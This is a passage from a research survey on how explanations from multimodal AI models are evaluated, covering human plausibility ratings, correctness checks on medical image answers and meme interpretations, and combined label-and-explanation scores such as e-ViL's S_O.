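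The safeguards also limit what the scores can show, because all the explanations were for correct answers and the team kept ratings only from people who had also answered correctly. The scores measure how convincing people find explanations for answers they already agree with, not how many people would accept a fluent defence of a mistake like output C's.

### Experts who have already read the reference

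Saakyan and colleagues asked a stricter question and included explanations for wrong labels. Two annotators with a background in linguistics reviewed 95 items from V-FLUTE, the team's dataset of metaphors, sarcasm and other figurative meaning in images and captions. They first saw the image, caption and reference explanation, and chose a label. If they chose correctly, they saw explanations from three models and judged whether each was adequate, meaning accurate, correct, complete and concise.

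Choosing the label first keeps the models' explanations from influencing that choice. But this is a weaker test than *e-ViL*'s because the reference explanation practically reveals the label, so the test mostly checks that the annotator has understood the reference. Annotators may need the reference for figurative language, because they can't fairly judge an explanation of sarcasm they have missed. When two experts did the labelling task themselves, their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was 89 out of 100 overall but only 69 for sarcasm.

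The disadvantage is that annotators have one good explanation in mind before they read the others. They may consider a different but equally valid explanation incomplete, so some problems with reference-based scores can return even though people give the ratings.

Annotators who rejected an explanation also chose a reason: it misdescribed the image, reasoned badly, left out the main point or was too long. The third reason is useful when an explanation is reasonable but incomplete. For a caption about two people looking at each other "in an almost hostile way", one model's explanation mentioned the tense faces in the picture but left out the iceberg imagery that the metaphor depended on. Someone who had also overlooked the icebergs would probably have accepted the explanation.

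Annotators judged 50.67% of GPT-4's explanations adequate, compared with 33.78% and 29.85% for two versions of LLaVA, an open multimodal model. An explanation counted as adequate or inadequate only if both annotators agreed, and their average kappa was 0.47. GPT-4's percentage corresponds to 38 of 75 explanations, so about a fifth of the 95 items were apparently excluded. The excluded items may well have been harder cases, where the annotators disagreed or chose the wrong label.

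### Model and human explanations of harmful memes

*Towards Explainable Harmful Meme Detection through Multimodal Debate between Large Language Models* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares human-written explanations from HatReD with explanations generated through a debate. One language model argues that a meme is harmful, and another argues that it is harmless. A smaller model then picks the label, and the argument for that label becomes the explanation. The team tried LLaVA and ChatGPT as debaters.

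GPT-4 rated explanations of 3,000 harmful memes from 1 to 5, and ten professional linguistic annotators rated explanations of 50. "Soundness" meant that an explanation seemed valid and logical, and "persuasiveness" that it seemed convincing.

| Quality | GPT-4: LLaVA | GPT-4: ChatGPT | GPT-4: human | People: LLaVA | People: ChatGPT | People: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 4.07 | 4.94 | 2.27 | 4.05 | 4.01 | 2.64 |
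| Readability | 4.71 | 4.98 | 2.36 | 3.99 | 3.95 | 3.96 |
| Soundness | 4.25 | 4.87 | 2.99 | 3.81 | 3.97 | 2.94 |
| Conciseness | 3.93 | 3.19 | 4.07 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 4.30 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.03 | 4.82 | 2.64 | 3.75 | 3.76 | 2.78 |

GPT-4 and the annotators both rated the models' explanations as more informative, sound and persuasive than the human-written ones. Their readability ratings differed sharply. GPT-4 gave the human-written explanations 2.36, while the annotators found them as readable as the models'. GPT-4 also rated ChatGPT clearly higher than LLaVA, but the annotators rated the two about equally. Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 rated ChatGPT higher because both models descend from the same earlier OpenAI model.

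GPT-4 was also poorly equipped to notice factual errors because it received a caption written by LLaVA instead of the image, so it couldn't recognize a mistake that the caption shared. The prompt didn't name the authors, but its template put ChatGPT's explanation first and the human-written one last. Any preference for a position would therefore have favored the same author every time.

The description of the human ratings doesn't mention hiding the source of each explanation from the annotators. Even if it was hidden, annotators could easily have guessed it from the length, since the human-written explanations averaged about 14 words, LLaVA's about 125 and ChatGPT's about 181.

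HatReD's templates left no room to describe the image or give background, so these results don't show that models explain memes better than people can. Other raters had found HatReD's reasons highly relevant to the implied hate, but a reason can state the hateful message accurately and still seem unconvincing next to a full paragraph.

The raters judged only the explanations that the system selected. Each debate also produces an argument for the wrong label, because the two debaters take opposite sides. Rating those arguments would have shown how convincing a model can be when it is wrong.

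### Explaining cartoons

Hessel and colleagues showed three crowd workers two explanations of each of 130 captioned cartoons, one written by a human and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. Workers preferred the human-written explanation in 67.7% of the comparisons. In an earlier comparison with a version of GPT-3 trained on such explanations, the figure was 87.8%.

The human explanations were much longer than HatReD's, averaging 60 words. One of the researchers wrote most of them after attempts to crowdsource them gave unsatisfactory results, and skipped cartoons whose jokes they didn't understand. The comparison was therefore mostly with one careful writer explaining jokes they understood, not with a typical person.

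GPT-4 also had some advantages. It received five example explanations and worked from people's descriptions of each cartoon, including what was unusual about it, so it didn't have to interpret the image. It still made mistakes about the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople look out of a hole at a man who has a cave, and the caption is a complaint about "modern architecture". GPT-4 explained the caption as a complaint about the hole, but it is about the cave.

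All three workers preferred the human explanation for 39 cartoons and GPT-4's for 8. They split two to one on the other 83, so most results were close. GPT-4 had usually misinterpreted the image in the 39 cartoons where it lost unanimously. In three of its 8 unanimous wins, the human explanation was slightly inaccurate, and in the other five both explanations made the same point in different styles. Errors therefore seem to have mattered more than style in the unanimous votes, at least when GPT-4 made them.

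*Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a survey of research on humor, still cites the 68% figure, although the GPT-4 version dates from May 2023. Ryan and colleagues ran a similar test on 70 web comics, ten from each of seven series, with newer models that could see the images. Two participants chose the best of seven explanations, one by a person and six by different models, and a third settled disagreements. The human explanation won 48 times (68.6%) and GPT-4o's 14 times. The researchers don't mention hiding who or what wrote each explanation.

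The two percentages are almost the same but measure different things, because the human explanation was compared with one other explanation in the first study and six in the second. If the chosen explanation in the second study was better than all the others, the human one was better than GPT-4o's on 48 to 56 comics (69% to 80%). GPT-4o is well behind current models, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

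Ryan and colleagues also had people rate the models' explanations of 350 comics individually, on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o averaged 5.80, with a median of 6.5. These scores suggest that it explained most comics well, but people rarely preferred its explanations to human ones. The researchers say that the models often gave general reasons, such as absurdity or surprise, which might not be the main point of the joke. A general reason can seem adequate until the reader sees a specific one. It is therefore better to use individual ratings to find out whether an explanation is acceptable and direct comparisons to see if a better one exists.

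### Whose judgement counts?

People can recognise a good explanation of a joke only if they get the joke or the explanation helps them get it. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose which of five captions belonged to a *New Yorker* cartoon. A professional with long experience of the contest got every answer right, while 21 non-experts averaged 53%. *e-ViL*'s rule, which excludes ratings from people who answer incorrectly, would exclude nearly half of the non-experts' ratings.

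The expert was much less successful at predicting which of two captions the public had found funnier. For captions ranked in the 30s and the 300s, the expert agreed with the public's ranking only 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. This result comes from only one expert, and the study didn't ask anyone to rate explanations. But it suggests that someone who reliably understands a joke may still be bad at predicting what other people will find funny.

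Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared experts and lay readers in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. The explanations were about predictions of credit approval and diabetes risk, not images. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people from the researchers' personal networks rated answers to users' questions. For each of 20 dialogues, they saw one answer from a fixed template and one from an OpenAI language model, in random order. The table shows the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

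| Quality | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Lay: template | Lay: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The experts rated the language model's answers as less accurate than the template's but more plausible, so even people who notice errors can find a text believable overall. The lay readers gave the language model a slightly higher score for accuracy, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.42). Feustel and colleagues present this as a reversal of the experts' view, but it is safer to conclude that the experts saw a difference in accuracy and the lay readers didn't clearly see one.

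Even the experts' result needs some caution. The researchers calculated agreement only for the three raters in each group who agreed most, and on factual correctness it was still close to zero in both groups. Not everyone rated all 20 dialogues, and some charts failed to display. The templates were sometimes technical and less polished, which may have made the language model's answers more appealing.

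The clearest errors were in answers about how much each input had contributed to a prediction. The language model sometimes misread the direction of the bars in a chart. Experts rated these answers 2.35 for accuracy, compared with 4.55 for the template's. Lay readers also rated them lower, 3.29 against 3.91, but still preferred them overall.

The choice of raters depends on what is being evaluated. Lay readers can judge whether an explanation is clear to them, which matters if they are the intended audience. People who know the subject, such as radiologists for a chest X-ray, should judge whether it gives the right reason. Averaging the two groups' ratings would hide cases where an explanation is clear but wrong.

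### Is plausibility what an explanation is for?

Plausibility can reasonably be treated as a goal in its own right, because even an accurate explanation fails if the listener can't follow it. Hessel and colleagues wrote their explanations "as if to a friend who doesn't 'get it' yet", so they considered a model successful if judges did not prefer the human explanations. This standard works well for jokes because readers can check the explanation against the cartoon. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers rely heavily on human preferences or scoring guides because jokes have many possible explanations. But it recommends also testing whether the text fits the image and identifies the intended target.

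The argument is weaker when readers can't check the explanation, as with the antisemitic meme described earlier, which makes sense only to someone who knows the word "goyim". The rating then depends as much on gaps in the reader's knowledge as on the quality of the explanation. It also doesn't show whether the explanation would help the reader make a better decision.

Critics also object that ratings reward length. The meme study seems to support this, since the longer explanations scored much higher on everything except conciseness and, for the human annotators, readability. But the higher scores may be deserved, because a longer explanation can include more of what a reader needs. Extra length also apparently stopped helping at some point, since ChatGPT's explanations were almost 50% longer than LLaVA's, yet the annotators rated the two almost equally for informativeness and persuasiveness.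 In the V-FLUTE study, the experts rarely considered excessive length the main problem.

More specific scoring guides can reduce the influence of style. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of text-only jokes, scores explanations only for accuracy and completeness, each from 0 to 5. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) uses a narrower test for *New Yorker* captions, checking whether an explanation covers a particular element of the joke. A short explanation that covers it passes, but extra details don't count against a longer one, so a model can still improve its chances by mentioning several possible interpretations.

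A related objection is that readers give higher ratings to explanations that sound confident. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Language models' explanations differ from human-written ones in length, vocabulary, content and certainty, so simply comparing the two can't isolate the effect of certainty. Researchers could test it by showing different readers the same explanation with only the certainty changed, for example "the caption is clearly sarcastic" and "the caption may be sarcastic". They would need to include wrong labels too, because that is where a confident tone does the most harm, whereas strong evidence can justify it.

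## Correctness about the image and the text

Readers can find an explanation convincing without comparing each statement with the picture, so researchers also check its correctness directly. A thorough check covers four parts:

- The image: does the picture show what the explanation describes?
- The text: does the explanation report the caption, question or case description accurately?
- Background knowledge: are the outside facts in the explanation true?
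- The step to the label: do these statements together support the label?

Output B, which gives a traffic jam as the reason why the flooded-street caption is sarcastic, divides up as follows.

| Part | Content of output B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The caption praises the weather | True |
| Image | A traffic jam fills the street | False |
| Background knowledge | Driving in a traffic jam is miserable | True for most people |
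| Step to the label | Cheerful words about a miserable drive suggest sarcasm | Reasonable, if there were a traffic jam |

Three of the four parts are correct, and so is the label. The false description doesn't change the label because a flood and a traffic jam both make the caption sound ironic. Counting correct labels therefore can't reveal the mistake, but the mistake could matter for the next post. If the model also describes an empty, sunny road as a traffic jam, it will label a sincere caption sarcastic.

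An explanation can also leave out the flood without saying anything false, so some studies rate completeness separately.

### Right diagnoses with flawed explanations

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* separately checked the image description, medical knowledge and reasoning in each explanation. The researchers gave GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, the first 100 in October 2023 and the rest in March 2024.

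Nine physicians, each from a different specialty, answered the questions in their own field and then rated each part of GPT-4V's responses against the journal's official explanations. A correct image description had to identify every key visual element. A partially correct one could miss minor details, while an incorrect one missed key elements, misinterpreted the image or described things that weren't there.

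GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, which corresponds to 169 right answers. The physicians answered 77.8% correctly without outside sources, and the difference from GPT-4V is small enough to be due to chance. When they could look things up, they answered 95.2% correctly. The table shows how many of GPT-4V's right answers came with a flawed explanation, with counts calculated from the reported percentages.

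| Part of the explanation | Flawed, out of 169 right answers |
|---|---|
| Image description | 46 (27.2%) |
| Medical knowledge | 15 (8.9%) |
| Reasoning | 21 (12.4%) |
| At least one part | 60 (35.5%) |

The three parts add up to 82 flaws in 60 explanations, so some explanations went wrong in more than one place.

The flaws varied in seriousness. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not link two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, to the same cause. In another, it correctly identified an eye condition but gave no sound reason to rule out another with the same main sign. A clinician might forgive the first mistake, but the second is more worrying because the correct answer looks like a lucky guess. If "partially correct" sections count as flawed, as these examples suggest, the 35.5% figure covers all explanations that were less than fully correct,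 and the share that would mislead a doctor is probably smaller.

The study also has no ratings of the physicians' own explanations, so it is unclear whether 35.5% is worse than a specialist would do. The researchers plan to make that comparison in future work.

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, looked at explanations for wrong answers as well. They tested a September 2023 version of GPT-4V on 150 image questions from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical students. GPT-4V answered 95 correctly and 55 incorrectly. Health care professionals compared its explanations with AMBOSS's expert-written ones, without knowing the source of either or whether GPT-4V's answer was right.

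For the right answers, they had no preference in 61 cases, preferred the expert in 19 and preferred GPT-4V in 15. For the wrong answers, they preferred the expert in 47 cases, had no preference in 8 and never preferred GPT-4V. The result for right answers seems more favourable than the 35.5%, but the two studies measured different things, and a reader who chooses between two explanations doesn't have to check every part of either.

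The professionals then looked for errors in the 55 explanations of wrong answers, and an explanation could contain several:

- 42 misread the image, for example by calling a bone in the foot a bone in the hand.
- 25 contained a reasoning error. In one example, GPT-4V diagnosed Chagas disease because the patient had travelled within the last three months, although the disease usually develops 10 to 20 years after infection.
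- 10 contained made-up information, such as the claim that the weight-loss drug Saxenda is insulin.

When Yang and colleagues added a short expert-written hint that described the image, 22 of the 55 wrong answers became right. This suggests that reading the image was the main obstacle in those cases. But AMBOSS writes its hints to guide students towards the answer, so they also show which details matter.

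A model can misread the image and still answer correctly because the text of the question is often enough to answer it. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 743 Image Challenge questions with and without the images. GPT-5 answered 80.9% correctly with the image and 67.6% without it, when guessing would give 20%. Gu and colleagues also read models' explanations and found correct answers justified by features that weren't in the image, but they don't report how often this happened.

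### Where newer models stand

The 35.5% figure is for a 2023 model and is out of date. The closest studies of newer models define errors differently, so their figures can't directly replace it, but they show how much has changed.

In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists rated responses to 92 image questions from Japan's board examination in diagnostic radiology on a scale from 1 to 5. They didn't know which model had written each response. GPT-4 Turbo, which is closely related to GPT-4V, received a median rating of 2 from both radiologists. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, received medians of 4 and 5 from the two radiologists.

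In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026), the same research group tested models from November 2025 on 94 questions from the next examination. This time, two radiologists rated the image findings separately from the overall response. The researchers classified a response as low-rated if the average rating for its findings was 2.5 or less.

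| Model | Right answers | Low-rated image findings | Minimum number of low ratings with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 35 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | 8 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Even if all 19 of GPT-5.1's wrong answers had low-rated findings, the other 15 low ratings must belong to right answers, so at least 20% of its right answers came with a poor description of the image. For Gemini 3 Pro, the minimum is about 2%. These numbers can't be compared with the 35.5%, because the true shares could be much higher and a rating of 2.5 or less indicates a worse description than "not fully correct" does. But they do show that models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they describe images, as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did.

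The radiologists also recorded what was wrong with the 109 low-rated responses:

- 47 described a lesion that didn't exist.
- 37 recognised the abnormality but got its location or characteristics wrong.
- 22 missed the key abnormality.
- 3, all from GPT-5.1, showed no sign of an attempt to interpret the image.

One question showed scans of a pregnant woman with an ovarian cyst. A nodule on the cyst's wall made it look like cancer. All four models correctly chose a benign endometriotic cyst, but the explanations from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 omitted the nodule, and GPT-5.1's also put the cyst on the wrong side of the body. Gemini 3 Pro's explanation covered the nodule in detail, including why it was probably harmless. A doctor reading either explanation that omitted the nodule could not tell whether the model had ruled out cancer or overlooked the main reason to suspect it.

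Results also depend on the type of image. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians reviewed explanations of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They judged 12 of 37 explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro fully correct and 20 completely incorrect, whereas radiologists had rated the same model highly on the Japanese examination. GPT-4o did worse, with 2 of 40 fully correct.

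Some researchers check individual steps instead of whole explanations. For *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), two medical experts examined 202 reasoning steps from 50 cases that each involved several images. They found errors in 44 steps (22%), and 34 of those errors were misread images. The error rate per explanation can be much higher. With about four steps per case, 63% of explanations would contain at least one error if errors occurred independently. But one misreading often leads to others, so the errors probably cluster in fewer cases.

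An explanation can also read smoothly even when most of its visual claims lack support. *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues* (2026) compared models' diagnostic dialogues with published case reports. Coherence averaged 4.54 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 4.29 for a Claude model, but the reports supported only 12% and 6% of their image findings. These low percentages probably overstate how many findings were false, because a case report doesn't list everything visible in its images, so a correct finding could count as unsupported.

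### Seeing what fits the diagnosis

Models seem to base some false descriptions on what an image is likely to show rather than on the image itself. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), several models given a blank image in place of an electrocardiogram still confidently described heart-attack patterns that matched one of the answer options.

In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this tendency in three of the latest models. For each of 40 diseases, they took a real chest X-ray compatible with the disease and generated two photographs of the same imaginary patient. One showed an external sign of the disease, and the other showed something similar but unrelated. For example, they paired an X-ray suggesting chickenpox pneumonia with one photo of chickenpox blisters and another of acne. Physicians reviewed all the images.

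Each model described every photo twice, once alone and once with the X-ray. The table shows how often each model reported a disease sign that wasn't in the unrelated photo and how often it missed a sign in the matching photo.

| Model | Invented a sign: photo alone | Invented a sign: with X-ray | Missed a sign: photo alone | Missed a sign: with X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
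| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

All three models invented more signs in the unrelated photos when they also saw an X-ray, though the increase for Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance. The invented signs tended to fit the disease the X-ray suggested. For example, GPT-6 Astra recognised pale yellow nail polish when it saw the photo alone. When it also saw an X-ray with fluid around the lungs, it described thickened, discoloured nails, which are a sign of yellow nail syndrome.

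The X-ray also helped the models find real signs in the matching photos, though not necessarily by improving how they read images. The models may have reported whichever signs would complete the diagnosis, whether or not the photo showed them, which would explain both the correct reports and the false ones. Testing on matching photos alone would have made the models seem more reliable than they were.

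These error rates don't apply to ordinary patients, because Banerjee and colleagues chose the unrelated photos to be confusing. They also told the models in the prompt that both images came from the same patient, which makes a shared cause more likely. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored each description by comparing it with a written caption of the photo, so it could have counted a real detail as invented if the caption left it out. The researchers did not score the diagnoses, so the study doesn't show how often a false description accompanied a correct diagnosis.

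### Memes and their intended meaning

Zhou and colleagues tested eight models on figurative memes from three datasets: FigMemes (political memes with six types of figurative meaning), Memotion 2 (sarcasm) and MET-Meme (metaphor). The models were versions of Aya Vision, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL with 4 to 72 billion parameters. All are open-weight models from 2025 and are well behind today's best.

The models tended to find figurative meaning even in memes that had none. FigMemes has 495 memes with none of the six types, but the largest model in each family assigned one to three types to most of them. The scores on the other two datasets show the same bias. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 score of 63.4 for sarcasm in Memotion 2 and 66.7 for metaphor in MET-Meme, because about half of the memes in each are positive. The eight models scored between 62.6 and 63.5 for sarcasm and between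 66.7 and 70.9 for metaphor. A correct "yes" from one of these models is therefore very weak evidence that it understood the meme.

Two annotators rated the explanations for 90 memes, 30 from each dataset, from 0 to 4 on seven criteria:

- Relevance: the explanation shows why the label applies.
- Consistency: it fits the label and doesn't contradict itself.
- Intended meaning, which the study calls "correctness": it conveys what the person who posted the meme meant.
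- Length: it isn't too wordy.
- Visual completeness: it covers the important parts of the image.
- Textual completeness: it covers the important parts of the text.
- Support: everything in it has a basis in the meme.

The models scored highest on textual completeness and lower on visual completeness. Most scored lowest on intended meaning, where both Aya models and the smallest Gemma averaged below 2, the middle of the scale. All eight models scored higher on consistency than on relevance. Their explanations usually agreed with their labels, but often failed to identify the target of the sarcasm or what the metaphor stood for.

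The largest Qwen model had the highest average F1 score for classification, but its explanations were better than those of the 32-billion-parameter version only on support. On the other criteria, they were about equal or slightly worse.

In one meme, water that spills away before it reaches a glass is a metaphor for failing to take in information. All eight models correctly labelled the meme a metaphor, but their explanations overlooked the spill and described the water as a symbol of "how information is absorbed and processed", nearly the opposite of what the meme means. Checking only the label would not reveal this mistake, because the meme would be a metaphor under either reading.

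Other examples went wrong in different ways:

- In one meme, a finger lifts a cat's nose so that its mouth opens as if to make an "A" sound. Aya Vision 32B saw the finger but interpreted it as a gesture for silence.
- A motivational meme shows a determined-looking baby with the words "Planning Like A Boss". Gemma 3 12B called it sarcastic because planning is often chaotic in reality. The description of the baby is accurate, but nothing in the meme supports the step to sarcasm.
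- The largest Qwen model also labelled the baby meme sarcastic, then wrote an explanation that there was no sarcasm.
- Another meme makes fun of people who spend $1,000 on a phone but resent paying 99 cents for an app. Half of the models missed the joke, which depends on knowing how people behave.

Over-interpretation, as in the "Planning Like A Boss" example, is the hardest of these errors to judge, because people may reasonably disagree about whether a meme is sarcastic. The annotators accepted some explanations for labels other than the gold label.

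### Does asking for an explanation reduce accuracy?

If a model writes its explanation first, the request for one could change the label. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues tested this with few-shot classification, in which a model sees a few labelled examples and then has to classify a new item. Their models saw one or five labelled photos for each of two to four classes, followed by a new photo. The researchers compared five kinds of output:

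1. Only the label.
2. A short explanation in ordinary sentences.
3. A list of visible features.
4. A list of features and their values, if-then rules for each class, and the rule that the new photo satisfies.
5. Statements in formal logic that define the classes, record what the photo shows and derive the label.

In the last four, the prompt placed the explanation before the label. The table shows the percentage of right labels.

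| Output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 93.8 |
| Ordinary sentences | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Features | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 |
| Features and rules | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 92.3 |
| Formal logic | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 |

Average accuracy falls as the type of explanation becomes more formal, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone. But most of the drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, which loses 12.1 points between the first condition and the last. Without it, the average falls only from 93.3% to 92.5%.

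Explanations in ordinary sentences, the format most moderators and doctors would read, barely reduced accuracy. Two of the four models were slightly more accurate with them, though differences this small could be due to chance. Formal logic also helped in one case, raising Llama 4 Scout's accuracy on photos of textures from 76.4% to 86.1%. The results are better evidence that an unfamiliar format can be too difficult for a small model than that explanations in general reduce accuracy.

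Gu and colleagues also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 medical image questions lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few questions, but neither study supports the idea that a model labels images more accurately just because it has to explain itself.

Accurate labels also didn't guarantee accurate explanations in the few-shot study. For example, a model could name the right flower species but give the wrong number of petals. The LLM judge scored lists of features highest for avoiding false claims, at 4.81 out of 5, compared with 4.46 for ordinary sentences. Formal logic scored almost as high as ordinary sentences, at 4.40, but it covered far less of the image and so had fewer chances to be wrong. Qwen3 VL 8B's formal explanations averaged 1.06 for coverage, close to the minimum of 1.

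Even a true and detailed description may not support the label. "It has a curly coat" is a good reason to call a dog a poodle if the only alternative is a beagle, but not if another curly-haired breed is also an option. The judge's score for naming features that distinguish the chosen class from the others fell from 3.86 with two classes to 3.40 with four, while the scores for the other eight qualities did not fall significantly. Seeing five examples of each class instead of one raised the score for distinguishing features by 0.26 points and accuracy by 7 percentage points.

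## Scoring the label and the explanation together

Researchers often report label accuracy in one table and explanation quality in another. These separate averages don't show how often a right label comes with a good explanation. If 80% of a model's labels are right and 80% of its explanations are good, the share of items with both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

### An example with 200 items

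Suppose a model labels and explains 200 memes. It gets 160 labels right, and 112 of those have a correct explanation. Readers find 144 of the explanations for right labels plausible, along with 28 of the 40 explanations for wrong labels. Researchers could describe these invented results in several ways:

| What the researchers count | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 160 of 200 | 80% |
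| Plausible explanations | 172 of 200 | 86% |
| Plausible explanations, right labels only | 144 of 160 | 90% |
| Correct explanations, right labels only | 112 of 160 | 70% |
| Right label and correct explanation | 112 of 200 | 56% |
| Wrong label and plausible explanation | 28 of 200 | 14% |

An ordinary classification benchmark would report the 80%. A study that has people rate every explanation would report the 86%, and one that, like *e-ViL*, collects ratings only for explanations of correct labels would report the 90%. The physicians who checked GPT-4V's correct answers to medical image questions produced a figure like the 70%. Few studies report either of the last two rows, but these matter most to a moderator because they show how often the model is right for the right reason and how often it makes a convincing mistake.

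For the medical study, the missing figure can be calculated by excluding the 60 right answers that had a flawed explanation. This lowers GPT-4V's score from 81.6% to 53% (109 of 207 questions).

The example also shows that a plausible explanation is only weak evidence that the label is right. Of the 172 plausible explanations, 28 (16%) accompany a wrong label, which is not much better than the 20% error rate for all items. An implausible explanation is more informative, since 12 of the remaining 28 (43%) accompany a wrong label. Even when the label is right, a plausible explanation can be incorrect. At least 32 of the 144 plausible explanations for right labels must be incorrect, because 48 right labels have an incorrect explanation and readers find only 16 explanations for right labels implausible.

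### Multiplying the two scores

*e-ViL* combines the label and the explanation in one number:

- S_T is the model's performance on the labels, which is usually accuracy.
- S_E is the average explanation score for items that the model labelled correctly.
- S_O = S_T × S_E is the overall score.

If S_T is accuracy, S_O is the average explanation score over all items, with every explanation of a wrong label scored 0. With n right labels out of N, S_T is n/N, and S_E is the sum of the explanation scores for those n items divided by n. Their product, S_O, is that sum divided by N.

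In the example, S_O is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 if S_E measures correctness, and 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 if it measures plausibility, so a joint score means little unless the researchers say what S_E measures. Multiplying accuracy by the plausibility of all explanations would be a mistake, because the result, 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.69, is not the share of items with both a correct label and a plausible explanation.

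The purpose of S_O is to prevent a model from doing well by explaining a few items nicely and neglecting the classification. This changed the ranking of the four models on VQA-X, the dataset of questions about photos:

| Model | S_T | S_E | S_O |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 80.5 | 71.5 | 57.6 |
| PJ-X | 76.4 | 65.4 | 49.9 |
| FME | 75.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 |
| RVT | 68.6 | 67.1 | 46.0 |

RVT had the second-best explanations but the lowest overall score, because it got the fewest answers right. On e-SNLI-VE, FME had the lowest explanation score but the second-highest overall score.

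RVT's explanation score may also have benefited from easier questions. Each model's S_E covers only the questions it answered correctly, so the four scores come from different samples. *e-ViL* considers using only questions that all four models answered correctly, but this would have favoured questions that the weakest model could handle. It would also have made the benchmark harder to reuse, since a future model might get some of those questions wrong.

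Because S_O is a product, it can also hide large differences between models. A model with 90% accuracy and an explanation score of 60% gets the same S_O as one with 60% accuracy and an explanation score of 90%, even though the second makes four times as many labelling mistakes. S_O is therefore only informative alongside S_T and S_E.

### Setting a minimum score

Saakyan and colleagues instead use a threshold for V-FLUTE. They score each explanation's similarity to the reference by averaging BERTScore and BLEURT, another learned similarity measure. If an explanation scores below the threshold, its label counts as wrong. F1@0 is the ordinary F1 score, while F1@53 and F1@60 require a similarity of at least 53 or 60 out of 100.

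| Model | F1@0 | F1@53 | F1@60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B trained on V-FLUTE and e-SNLI-VE | 74.91 | 62.34 | 48.80 |
| GPT-4 with five examples | 69.36 | 61.95 | 49.81 |
| Claude 3 Opus with five examples | 67.79 | 58.70 | 35.32 |
| LLaVA-7B trained only on e-SNLI-VE | 54.34 | 4.11 | 0.55 |

The last model shows why a joint score is useful. Its labels score only slightly above the roughly 50 expected from guessing, and almost none of its explanations resemble the references. Scores also fell more for metaphors in the image than in the caption, which suggests that visual metaphors are harder for models to explain.

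The gaps between models depend heavily on the exact threshold. Claude 3 Opus is about 3 points behind GPT-4 at a threshold of 53 and more than 14 points behind at 60. GPT-4 also overtakes the trained LLaVA model at 60, but it had an advantage because it drafted many of the reference explanations. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scoring may favour text similar to GPT-4's and recommend paying more attention to F1@0.

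The researchers chose a threshold of 53 because it best predicted whether their two expert annotators would find an explanation adequate, with an F1 score of 0.77. Accepting every explanation would have scored about 0.55, so the threshold helps, but it still makes many mistakes. The 0.77 is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose and tested the threshold on the same explanations.

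S_O and F1@60 both give an item no credit if its label is wrong, so they don't measure the quality of its explanation. A four-cell table of right and wrong labels against valid and invalid explanations keeps this information. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) counts an explanation as valid if the image supports it and it is consistent with the model's decision, even if that decision is wrong. Training on written reasoning raised the share of items with a valid explanation and a right decision from 32.9% to 58.9%, averaged over four models, and lowered the share with neither from 21.8% to 5.9%. After training, about 35% of items still had one without the other, so label accuracy and explanation validity have to be measured separately.

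### Can an explanation of a wrong label be right?

The *e-ViL* formula assumes that an explanation is always false when it justifies a wrong answer. *e-ViL* calls this a simplification. The assumption is reasonable for output C, which justifies the label "not sarcastic" for the flooded-street post by treating the caption as sincere, but it fails in some cases.

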